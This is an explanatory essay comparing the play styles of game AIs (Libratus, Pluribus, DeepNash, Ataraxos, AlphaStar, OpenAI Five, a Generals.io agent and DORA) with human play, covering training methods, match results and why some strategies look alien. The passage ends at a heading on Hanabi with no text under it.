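In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player hold'em against four top specialists over 20 days. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, and beat each of the four. It won an average of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand. If the two sides had been equally strong, a margin this large would have occurred by luck about once in 5,000 matches.

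Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus first computed a rough plan for the whole game, then worked out a finer strategy for the rest of a hand when it reached a later stage. Refining a strategy during play is harder than in chess, because the best way to play particular cards depends on how the player would have played other cards in the same spot. Libratus therefore made each finer strategy fit the overall plan instead of solving the rest of the hand in isolation.

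In a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, Sandholm says that the techniques use no expert poker knowledge or human data. During the match, Libratus kept no statistics on its opponents and ignored any cards they showed. Human play did influence which situations the program studied, but not how it learned to play them. Between sessions, it computed replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used and that its simplified game had left out.

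Libratus's bets ranged from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot, and it used extreme sizes in situations where professionals never had. A person watching could recognise such a bet as a bluff or a bet with a strong hand, but would not have expected its size. Most of the strangeness follows from the arithmetic of the single-bet game, in which a player who bets twenty times the pot needs to bluff almost as often as they bet with a strong hand. Few people could keep that balance, and a player who gets it wrong loses a lot of chips to an opponent who notices.

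Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* introduced Pluribus, which plays six-player poker. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, it learned from scratch by playing against copies of itself. It relies on this training alone in the first round of betting. In later rounds it looks several moves ahead, allowing for different strategies the other players might adopt, but does not calculate to the end of the hand.

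Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the players could study one another's habits, and they shared $50,000 in prize money based on their results. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. Facebook AI calculates that this would come to about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, which professionals consider a decisive margin. The estimate is a little less than two standard errors above zero, so the match is fairly good evidence that Pluribus was the better player, but only weak evidence of the size of its advantage. Professionals also lost in a second format, in which one professional played against five copies of the program.

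On some points, Pluribus learned to play as professionals do. Early in training it tried limping, which means entering a hand by paying only the minimum, but it gradually stopped doing so except as the player who has already paid half the big blind. *Let's Read*, a forum post on Pluribus, gives the usual argument against limping, that a player should raise with a good hand and fold a bad one. Pluribus learned to avoid limping without studying any human hands, so the advice probably reflects the game more than poker culture.

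AFP's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019) reports that Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. A player makes a donk bet by ending one round of betting with a call and opening the next with a bet. Most players avoid the move as weak, according to Carnegie Mellon University. They normally leave the next bet to whoever bet last and seemed to have the stronger hand. But the next shared card may improve the caller's likely hands more than the other player's, and then a bet makes sense. Brown thought some of the program's strategies might change how professionals play.

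Darren Elias, one of the professionals who played against Pluribus, told AFP that its main strength was its use of mixed strategies. He said people try to do the same, but most cannot choose at random perfectly and consistently. On this view, Pluribus played the way good players try to play, but did it better. People who try to be random tend to fall into patterns, so a player without patterns looks unusual to professionals who look for them.

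Pluribus also shows that self-play can work with six players. With that many, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, and two players could in principle team up against a third. But poker's rules forbid cooperation, usually only one player wins the pot, and most fold early, so many hands soon come down to two people. In Diplomacy, by contrast, players need allies to make progress. The number of players therefore seems to matter less than whether they need each other's cooperation.

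### DeepNash and the value of a secret

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Before play, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board. The pieces include a Flag, six Bombs that cannot move, and movable pieces ranked from 1, the Spy, to 10, the Marshal. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. But the Spy beats the Marshal if the Spy attacks, and only a Miner, ranked 3, can remove a Bomb. Capturing the Flag wins the game.

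A hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and a program can consider each of them. In Stratego, one player's pieces can start in more than 10³³ arrangements, so the methods behind Libratus and Pluribus do not carry over. DeepMind's program DeepNash therefore does not use search. It also has no explicit model of its opponent and does not separately estimate which piece is where during a game. Its network takes the visible board, the ranks each piece could still have and the last 40 moves as input, and outputs a probability for each move.

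Perolat and colleagues trained it with a rule that repeats three steps:

1. They change the reward. On top of the game's result, each player pays a cost for choosing an action more often than a reference strategy would: η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a)), where π(a) is the player's probability for the action, π_ref(a) is the reference's, and η sets the strength of the cost. The opponent receives whatever the player pays, which keeps the game zero-sum. Averaged over the player's actions, this is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as action probabilities move away from those of a reference.
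2. They let self-play run on the changed game until it settles. The probability of each action grows at the rate π(a) · (Q(a) − Q̄), where Q(a) is what the action earns and Q̄ is the average over all actions. Actions that do better than average become more common.
3. They make the strategy on which self-play settled the new reference and start again.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Without the penalty, the players' strategies keep cycling, because whenever one favours heads, the other gains by changing. Perolat and colleagues start both players with a reference strategy that shows heads 99.9% of the time, and set η to 0.2. Self-play then settles with the matching player showing heads 90% of the time and the other player 26%. When those strategies become the new reference, the figures change to about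 47% and 39%. Further rounds bring both towards the equilibrium of 50%.

A larger η makes each round settle faster but keeps the result closer to the reference, so training needs more rounds. The reference starts as random play and is then always the program's own earlier strategy, so it has no human content. DeepNash also removes very unlikely moves and a few obvious mistakes before it plays.

In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42. That placed it third in both the site's yearly and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs. One of them, Celsius1.1, won a few games, mostly by using a strong piece early on to capture as much as it could. This gamble usually fails, but even a perfect equilibrium player would sometimes lose to it.

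DeepNash's results on Gravon may overstate its strength. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most strong players had left the site by the time DeepNash played there, and that the site's final ranking for 2022 listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. It played at an expert level but was not yet as good as the best human players.

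DeepNash's set-ups would look sensible to a human player. It almost always placed the Flag on the back row, often behind Bombs. It usually put its two highest pieces on different sides of the board, with the Spy near the 9 or an 8 to guard against the enemy Marshal. It kept Miners at the back because they become more useful late in the game, and, like strong players, it seldom put Bombs on the front row. It varied these patterns across billions of arrangements. Occasionally it left the Flag without Bombs, which experts consider a good idea because it makes the endgame harder for the opponent.

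DeepNash also learned to give up pieces for information. In one game, it had lost a 7 and an 8, while its opponent had lost nothing of comparable rank. But it had located the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s. Its own remaining pieces were all still hidden, and only two had moved. DeepNash's network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and DeepNash won. In another game, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave the move zero probability, presumably because the capture would have revealed the 9.

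Perolat and colleagues show several bluffs by DeepNash. In one game, it chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece ranked 2, as a player might do with the Marshal. The opponent sent the Spy to ambush the Scout and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its Marshal as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8. DeepNash also moved a Scout toward the enemy Marshal as if it were a Spy, which helped it capture a 5 a few moves later.

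These examples easily pass the recognition test. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) describes DeepNash's tactical decisions as ones people often make. But DeepNash's builders chose the games, and they say they describe its play as a human observer naturally would, with words such as "deception". A handful of good bluffs doesn't show how often DeepNash tried similar moves that failed, or how often people would have tried them.

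The expert judgement is not independent either. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) quotes Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, in favour of the occasional unprotected Flag, but he was also a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper. From June 2021, he helped to find weaknesses in successive versions of DeepNash, and the team used his findings to improve it. Although DeepNash trained on no human games, de Boer therefore helped to decide which faults its builders would fix. In the paper, he also expected DeepNash to do very well at a world championship, but the demonstration games in 2023 only partly bore this out.

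### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the program that later beat Pim Niemeijer, cost far less to train than DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash played about 5.5 billion training games at a cost of $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos played about 160 million and cost less than $8,000. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves, and both learn through self-play. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the team released its results in 2025 and published them in *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

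Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move. A third network, the belief network, proposes arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces that fit the game so far. It learned to do this from games that the finished program played against itself. With 20 legal moves to consider, Ataraxos samples about 50 arrangements and tries each move in each of them. This gives 1,000 continuations of 40 moves, with the move network playing both sides. For every legal move, the program averages the network's forecasts at the end of the continuations that began with it. It then adjusts its probabilities:

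new probability ∝ e^(q / 0.022) · π^(10/11) · ρ^(1/11)

Here q is the average forecast, π is the move network's original probability, and ρ is the probability under random play. Suppose forecasts run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and two moves have the same π and ρ. If one move's forecast is 0.02 higher, it becomes about two and a half times as likely as the other, and if it is 0.1 higher, more than 90 times as likely. Ataraxos then picks a move at random using the new probabilities. In Go, more search concentrates play on one move, but here the search changes the probabilities and still leaves a mix of moves.

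With search, Ataraxos reached an Elo rating of 2,218, compared with 2,095 for the move network alone. When Sokota and colleagues removed the search's pull towards the network's original probabilities, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks in its own network that other opponents did not share. Guessing the hidden pieces well mattered less, since the rating was still 2,148 with beliefs suited to an opponent who moves at random.

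The simulated opponent always plays as Ataraxos would, whoever the real opponent is, so the program does not try to exploit a particular person's mistakes. A person, however, can look for mistakes in the program. Researchers call a fixed agent's weakness to such an opponent its exploitability, and measure it by how much an opponent trained specifically against the agent can win from it. Computing this exactly is infeasible for a game as large as Stratego, but the match against Niemeijer was a demanding practical test.

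Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks in July 2025. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. De Boer considered this fixed strategy a large handicap for the program, but Niemeijer won only once. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* makes all the games available, so other players can judge the style.

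### What players noticed

People who had played against Ataraxos or studied its games told its builders that it departs from human play in many ways, beginning with how it sets up its pieces. It puts strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and places more Bombs on the two forward rows. It also hides the Flag more often in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. Its set-ups are less predictable than people's, although it surrounds the Flag with Bombs about two thirds of the time.

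The Stratego program's movements reveal little about which piece is which. It keeps its Scouts for longer than people do. It uses some common bluffs sparingly and makes others that people consider much too risky. As in poker, players can see that the program is bluffing but disagree with its choice of bluffs.

Some of the complaints are about manners. When Ataraxos is behind, it stalls and harasses its opponent to slow the game down, which some players find rude. Some of its gambles strike people as arrogant because they seem to assume that the opponent will not respond well. Human players care about how opponents see them and may give up a small advantage to avoid offence. A program trained only against itself, with a reward that counts only wins, draws and losses, has no reason to do so, which is enough to make it seem alien at times.

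Players also found the program uncannily lucky, as if it always had the right piece in the right place. One explanation is that its varied set-ups and unrevealing moves leave many possibilities open, so the opponent has to guard against several threats at once and often guesses wrong. The losing player can't easily tell this from luck. If that is right, the impression comes from good mixing, and a player could understand why the program seems lucky without being able to predict its moves.

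Sokota and colleagues report that games between two copies of Ataraxos are much longer than games between people and end in a draw much more often. Its games against Niemeijer took between 165 and 1,420 moves, averaging about 610, and a fifth were drawn. Yet none of its 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship was drawn. Long games and draws therefore depend on the opponent as well as on the program's style. Two evenly matched players who defend well will find it hard to beat each other, as strong chess players do. The training rules also end a game as a draw after 100 moves without a battle, whereas the site used for the match allows 200.

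Ataraxos takes a draw in the opening more readily than people do when playing on would, on average, lose more than it gains. It did this in the eleventh game against Niemeijer. Its reward for a draw is zero, so a draw is better than any attack with a negative expected reward. People may attack in the same position because they hope their opponent will make a mistake or because they want an interesting game.

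### Whether stronger play looks less human

The evidence from DeepNash and Ataraxos does not establish that Stratego programs became less human as they became stronger. Their use of Bombs seems to fit that trend, since DeepNash avoided putting them in the front row, as strong players do, while Ataraxos uses forward Bombs more often than people. But the two programs also had different training methods, and their builders reported different things about them. The DeepNash team picked out behaviour that a top player might be expected to master, while the Ataraxos team asked how its program differed from top players. Almost any strong player's games would contain examples of both.

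Ataraxos, however, became clearly stronger with search without a great change in style, according to Sokota and colleagues, who built it. In Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego, the program without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won 31 games and lost 14, with 5 draws, even though he had by then learned about its set-ups.

Pluribus moved closer to human practice on limping as it trained, but it still made donk bets far more often than professionals do. AlphaGo Zero's corner play in Go was similarly mixed, moving first towards professional sequences and then away from them. Early training may bring a program closer to people because it removes blunders that no expert would make. As the program gets stronger, it could then adopt some human habits and reject others. The evidence from poker and Stratego is too thin to say which happens more often.

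Researchers could find out by saving versions of Ataraxos throughout a training run and comparing each version's set-ups and bluffing rates with those of human players of different strengths. The code is public and a full run costs less than $8,000, so the main obstacle is collecting enough human games in which the hidden pieces are known.

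## Real-time games: StarCraft, Dota 2 and Generals.io

StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io are played in real time, with all players acting at once. As in Stratego, some information is hidden, since players see only the parts of the map near their own units, but these games also reward speed and precision. Two of them take thousands of decisions to finish. Self-play has trouble getting started in such long games, so designers have to guide it, and their guidance can make an agent's play look human. An agent's speed, however, can make an ordinary plan look alien.

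### Why self-play needs help in long games

Self-play learns from the difference between winning and losing, so it needs games that somebody wins. A game of Go played at random still ends with a winner after a few hundred moves. To win StarCraft II, a player has to gather resources, build an army, find the opponent and destroy all of their buildings. If this took only ten correct choices in a row, and a random player had a one in ten chance of making each one, that player would succeed once in ten billion attempts. The real odds are far worse because each step has about 10²⁶ possible actions and a ten-minute game has thousands of steps, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

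Even after an agent has learned to win, self-play can get stuck on whatever strategy it learned first. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units before it has learned to use aircraft well. The difficulty of finding good strategies that pay off only after the agent has mastered them is part of what researchers call the exploration problem.

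### AlphaStar: human games and a league of opponents

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. This training alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

Self-play then improved the program, while two further uses of human data kept it close to human play. The first was a KL penalty like DeepNash's, but it used the imitation network as a fixed reference instead of the program's own earlier strategy. The second was a reward for following human build orders, the sequences in which players construct buildings and units. In many training games, the program received the first 20 items of the build order from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for matching them. When it played against people, it could choose its own build order.

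StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against its latest copy may forget how to beat older ones. DeepMind therefore trained its agents in a league that included frozen copies of past agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played most often against the opponents they found hardest to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. An exploiter could use a trick that would fail against most other players, because its purpose was to make the main agents learn a defence.

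After 44 days, the training league contained almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues found about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. The main agents played anonymously on the official server, where they reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

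To measure how much the human data mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions of AlphaStar with some of it removed:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Imitation without self-play | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for human build orders | 1,540 |

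On this scale, a program that does nothing has a rating of 0, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent has 418. AlphaStar trained without human data rated below that opponent. When training started from imitation of human players, self-play added only 84 points unless the penalty also kept the program near human play. The penalty probably helped by preserving strategies that the program would otherwise have abandoned before learning to use them well.

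These test versions trained for a limited time, on one map and with one race, so their ratings don't rule out learning StarCraft through self-play alone. They are also of little use for judging style, because they were too weak to have much strategy to compare with a person's. It remains unknown which of AlphaStar's human habits would have appeared without human data.

### OpenAI Five: rewards written by hand

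In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, who earns gold and experience by killing enemies and buys items with the gold to become stronger. OpenAI trained its team, OpenAI Five, for ten months, the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play (OpenAI, 2019).

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), games lasted about 20,000 steps, so the team rewarded the agent during play for things that players generally agree are good. A win earned 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, each unit of gold earned 0.006, and a hero's death subtracted 1. The team wrote these rewards at the start of the project, based on its own knowledge of the game.

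Such rewards can make heroes selfish, so each hero also received a share of what its teammates earned:

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Here ρ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ is a number OpenAI called "team spirit". OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so heroes learned mainly from their own rewards early on and shared every reward equally by the end.

People also shaped OpenAI Five's play through fixed scripts that bought items and chose which abilities to improve. In training, the program randomly varied the lists of items to buy, using statistics on what people buy. This was its only use of data from human games.

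The team still learned many human strategies that nobody had written down for it. OpenAI (2018) reports that its heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games, but within hours they were collecting gold and dividing up the map's three main paths, or lanes, as people do. Later, the team often gave up its safest lane to attack the enemy's safest lane. Professionals had adopted this plan only in the previous few years, and the commentator Blitz said it took him eight years of play to learn about it. The rewards for gold and buildings may have made the plan easier to find, but they did not specify it.

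OpenAI also trained agents without the extra rewards, rewarding them only for winning. In a simpler game with one hero on each side, such an agent took about ten times as long to train but still reached semi-professional level. In a small experiment with full teams, such an agent easily surpassed a hand-written program but remained far below OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues report that it played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights later in the game. This suggests that the team fights come from the game itself, while skill in the opening depends more on the hand-written rewards or on longer training.

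In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Human teams abandoned almost half of the games they lost, but OpenAI Five still won 99% of the games they finished. All of these games used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, which ruled out many strategies that people normally use.

As OpenAI Five became stronger, its play became more human, according to the comments that Berner and colleagues collected. Early versions staked everything on large group fights and could not recover if opponents avoided them. Later versions gave more resources to their strongest heroes and avoided fights when behind, as people do. This trend may not continue in stronger agents. A second agent, trained from scratch with the final settings, won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG, but the comments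 don't cover its style. Those losses also show that the original agent was far from perfect, so its unusual habits aren't necessarily good ones.

OpenAI Five could also play alongside people, although it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI reports that testers felt supported by their computer teammates and enjoyed the games, but these impressions don't show how much the program helped mixed teams win.

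### Generals.io: a shorter distance to the first win

Generals.io is a simpler game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Each player has a base, called a general, and an army that grows as the player takes more territory. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general, whose location is hidden at first. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for this game without human games or hand-written rewards. The agent received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it trained only against its current self.

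Starting the generals closer together solved the exploration problem. In the official game, they are at least 17 steps apart, and a random player almost never captures one. Training began with them 2–6 steps apart, so even clumsy attacks sometimes succeeded. Once the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent, the distance increased. The four later stages used distances of 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and 17–28 steps. This schedule makes early wins more likely but doesn't reward any particular way of playing at full distance.

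The Generals.io agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It then spent two months on the public two-player ladder and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, by 32 to 18.

An earlier learning agent, zero v3, had imitated expert games and received extra rewards for progress. Without those rewards, its self-play had led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new agent won 22 of 23 games against zero v3 and lost the other because of a connection failure. Extra rewards still sped up learning in experiments by Straka and colleagues, but their advantage shrank from 150 Elo points after 24 hours to 90 after 48. The earlier agent may not have trained long enough to stop playing too aggressively.

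Early aggression also appeared in the other two games. OpenAI Five began with risky group fights, and agents in the first AlphaStar league favoured quick surprise attacks but later dropped them. This is probably because untrained opponents cannot defend themselves, so a crude attack is the first plan that works. Human beginners often discover such attacks for the same reason.

Straka and colleagues describe their agent's strength in detail but not its style. They say the game allows feints, surprise attacks through unseen territory and well-timed expansion, but they do not measure how often the agent uses them. The main text includes no expert commentary on the agent's games and does not compare its moves with people's. Apart from results and training experiments, its only finding is that one part of the network tends to focus on where the enemy general is hidden. The lack of a comparison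 is unfortunate because Generals.io would be a better test than StarCraft or Dota 2 of whether a long real-time game by itself leads to human strategies. The games are public, so other researchers could still make the comparison.

### Odd habits and which ones people copied

AlphaStar built more workers at a base than players normally consider efficient. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of its first matches against professionals, lists this among the strategies that emerged as the league of agents developed. Each extra worker adds less income than the one before, but extra workers can replace those lost in a raid or move straight to a new base, which may be why the strategy helped. Agents in the league also learned to sacrifice two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

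Of the two professionals who faced AlphaStar in those matches, Dario "TLO" Wünsch said that it turned well-known strategies on their heads, while Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was surprised by its "very human style of gameplay". Both could be right, since AlphaStar began with human strategies and then changed them. The two men also faced different agents, and *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* reports that these tended to use different units and strategies.

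OpenAI Five's most conspicuous habit was buying back dead heroes. When a hero dies, the player can wait for it to return or pay gold to bring it back at once. People usually save this for emergencies. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019), an analysis of the games against OG, describes frequent buybacks followed by a return to gathering gold as something a frustrated human player might do. OpenAI Five did this with most of its heroes from about the ninth experience level. According to Dotabuff, this kept the team's lead in experience and let it fight with all five heroes.

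Player.One's *AI sweeps TI8 champion OG* quotes a different explanation, given by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, that the program generally prefers short-term gains. The hand-written rewards may have encouraged this. OpenAI Five earned points for collecting gold and did not lose them when it spent the gold. It therefore lost almost no points by buying back a hero, and a hero who returned sooner could earn more. The program had at least learned the buyback habit, because OpenAI had replaced its buyback script with the network's own choices in December 2018, four months before the match.

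OpenAI Five also moved its heroes between lanes much more often than people do and divided gold more evenly. Dotabuff points out that a human team, CDEC, used similar movements when it came second at the 2015 world championship. Some of the program's other preferences came from its weaknesses. For example, it placed a low value on the hero Earthshaker because it had trouble with the geometry of his wall-creating ability.

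The clearest case of people copying an agent comes from OpenAI's earlier program for one-on-one Dota 2. Dozens of professionals trained against it, and Blitz said that everyone had adapted to its fast pace. OpenAI reports this but gives no measurements of how people's play changed. For the full team game, Dotabuff recommended that players try the program's habits, but that doesn't show that anyone adopted them. Some readers replied that the strategy worked only because heroes who could have stopped it were missing. None of the professionals DeepMind quotes mentions copying AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers.

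### Strategy or speed

A program can seem alien because of what it plans or because of how fast and precisely it acts. DeepMind changed AlphaStar's limits between its first matches and its later games on the public ladder, which helps to separate the two:

| | First matches, announced in January 2019 | Ladder games, announced in October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units on the map at once | A camera that the program had to move |
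| Limit on actions | Looser | 22 actions in five seconds |
| Average actions per minute | About 280 | 200 to 259, depending on the race |
| Average delay | 350 milliseconds | About 110 milliseconds, plus a planned wait of about 370 |

In the first matches, AlphaStar won all ten games against TLO and MaNa. Some of its manoeuvres, such as complicated attacks from several sides and very precise use of Blink, a short-range teleport, resembled those of programs known for inhuman speed. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions, since it averaged fewer actions per minute than MaNa (390) or TLO (678). But TLO's figure includes rapid repeated keystrokes, and averages don't show how fast AlphaStar acted in the few seconds of fighting that can decide a game. DeepMind later added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. After the ten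 losses, MaNa beat a version that had to move the game's camera to see different parts of the map, but that version had trained for only seven days, so the camera may not have been the reason it lost.

The stricter limits removed much of this advantage. When AlphaStar played as Protoss, the race it had used in the first matches, it exceeded 537 actions per minute only 0.1% of the time. People exceeded 907 actions per minute equally rarely. TLO, who helped set the limits and co-authored the paper by Vinyals and colleagues, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman.

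AlphaStar's strategies still seemed strange. In DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer compares its speed to that of the best players but calls its style "unimaginably unusual". DeepMind had also retrained the program and extended it to all three races, so we can't isolate the effect of speed, but his comments suggest that speed was not the only reason AlphaStar seemed alien.

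Speed can also affect which strategies an agent learns. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar became weaker when they raised its action limit. They suggest that it may have spent more of its training perfecting its control of individual units and less learning varied strategies.

In Generals.io, the rules limit each player to one move per half-second turn, so the agent cannot win by making more moves than a person. It may still benefit from never getting tired or losing track of part of the board.

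OpenAI Five's reactions became slower as the project went on. Its average reaction time was 80 milliseconds in June 2018 and 217 milliseconds in the final version in 2019, compared with about 250 milliseconds for people in simple laboratory tests. Observers noted in both years that it gave supporting heroes more resources than people do, so this habit probably did not depend on very fast reactions.

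OpenAI Five attacked with badly wounded heroes in situations where people usually retreat, and Berner and colleagues describe it as finely tuned to when the risk was worth taking. This behavior is harder to separate from the program's precision, because it received the exact health of every visible unit at each step, whereas a person has to estimate quickly whether a hero will survive the next few blows. An attack that is a good choice for the program can therefore be a bad one for a person who can't judge the danger as accurately.

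## Several ways to play well: Diplomacy and cooperative games

An agent that learns to beat copies of itself at chess, Go or poker usually beats people too. In games where the agent needs allies or partners, success with copies doesn't reliably carry over to people, because a plan that works perfectly between copies can fail with anyone who expects a different one.

### When equilibria mix and when they clash

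Suppose two groups of researchers train programs for the same two-player zero-sum game, and the programs find different equilibria. Each program is still guaranteed the value of the game for its seat, so when the two play each other, the average result is the same as if one group had trained both. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call such equilibria interchangeable in *The Hanabi Challenge*.

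In one cooperative game, two players each press one of k buttons without talking. Both earn a point if they press the same button and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are two buttons, and a program training with a copy of itself starts with a 51% chance of pressing left. It earns 0.51 points on average by pressing left and 0.49 by pressing right, so training makes it press left more often until it always does. A program that starts at 49% ends up always pressing right, and in both cases the program and its copy score a point every time.

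Each training run is equally likely to settle on any of the k buttons, so two separately trained programs press the same one with probability 1/k. With two buttons, the average score falls from 1 to 1/2, and with ten it falls to 1/10. More self-play doesn't help, because each program already has a perfect score with its copy. Each additional choice makes full agreement less likely. If a task involves three separate choices between two options, the programs agree on all three only one time in eight.

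People can do better than the 1/k chance of matching at random if one option stands out to them. Two strangers who have to name the same side of a coin will probably both say heads. A program that has learned only from its own games lacks the shared background that makes heads stand out.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) found the same problem in a simulated traffic game. Ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals, each seeing only the squares around it. Agents from different training runs sometimes settled on opposite sides of the road. They earned high rewards with their training partners but lower rewards with agents that kept to the other side.

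### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy allows an unusually direct comparison, because people play it both as a two-player and as a seven-player game. In the standard game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, every player gives one order to each of their units, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders.

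In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, to play the version of Diplomacy without messages, using no data from human games. On each turn, one network proposes up to 50 combinations of orders for each player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA then uses regrets, much as the poker programs do, to find a mixture of these combinations that is close to an equilibrium for that turn. To find good orders that the first network does not propose, it changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in good combinations and keeps the changes that do better.

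The two-player version, France against Austria, has the same map, orders and victory condition as the full game. Five leading players of this version, including the one ranked first on the site webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA after practicing against it as much as they wanted. DORA scored 87%. To correct for luck in DORA's random choices, Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders it had drawn each turn with the average of its mixture, given what the opponent had done, and subtracted the difference. This lowered the score to 78%. As France, the harder side, DORA still scored 66%.

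For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent at a time against six copies of another. A win scores 100%, and in a draw the surviving players share the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. Seven equally good agents would average 14.3% each. SearchBot, the main rival, had learned from human games and used search.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
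|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below the 14.3% average when one copy played against six of the other. A difference in strength alone could explain one of these low scores but not both, because the stronger agent should have scored above average. The two DORA runs are even clearer evidence that strength alone doesn't explain the results, because they used the same method and differed only in their random starting points.

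The 11.0% score is less striking by itself, because it is only about two standard errors below 14.3%, and DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates people. The seven-player DORA also had smaller networks than the two-player one and looked for overlooked orders during only part of its training, so it may not have reached its full strength. But a much higher score was possible, since an agent that the same researchers trained from human games reached 36.3% among six SearchBots. No people took part in the seven-player tests, so DORA's compatibility with human players is inferred from its results with programs that learned from people.

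### Why support orders create conventions

All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so one unit can drive out another only with support from a neighbouring unit, which gives up its own move to strengthen the attack. The support order must name both the attacking unit and its destination, and it has no effect if the attacker goes somewhere else.

Suppose two allies each have one unit next to the same enemy unit. The first can attack with the second's support, or the other way round. Both plans work equally well, but if both allies attack, both attacks fail, and if both give support, nobody attacks. If the allies could attack any of three enemy units, they would have six equally good plans. Two agents that had each learned one of these at random would agree one time in six. People playing the usual game could send messages to agree on a plan, but this version forbids them.

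Six copies of DORA have the same habits, so their orders match. A seventh player with different habits neither gets nor gives useful support. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that different choices of who attacks, who supports and where to attack can each be stable. In the two-player game, there are no allies and the same player orders both the attack and its support, so the orders always match.

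Six-player poker has little of this problem, because no bet depends on another player making a particular matching move. This helps explain why Pluribus could do well alone against five professionals. Conventions can matter even when a game is not fully cooperative, as in Diplomacy, where players also compete for a fixed total score.

### Hidden meanings in Hanabi

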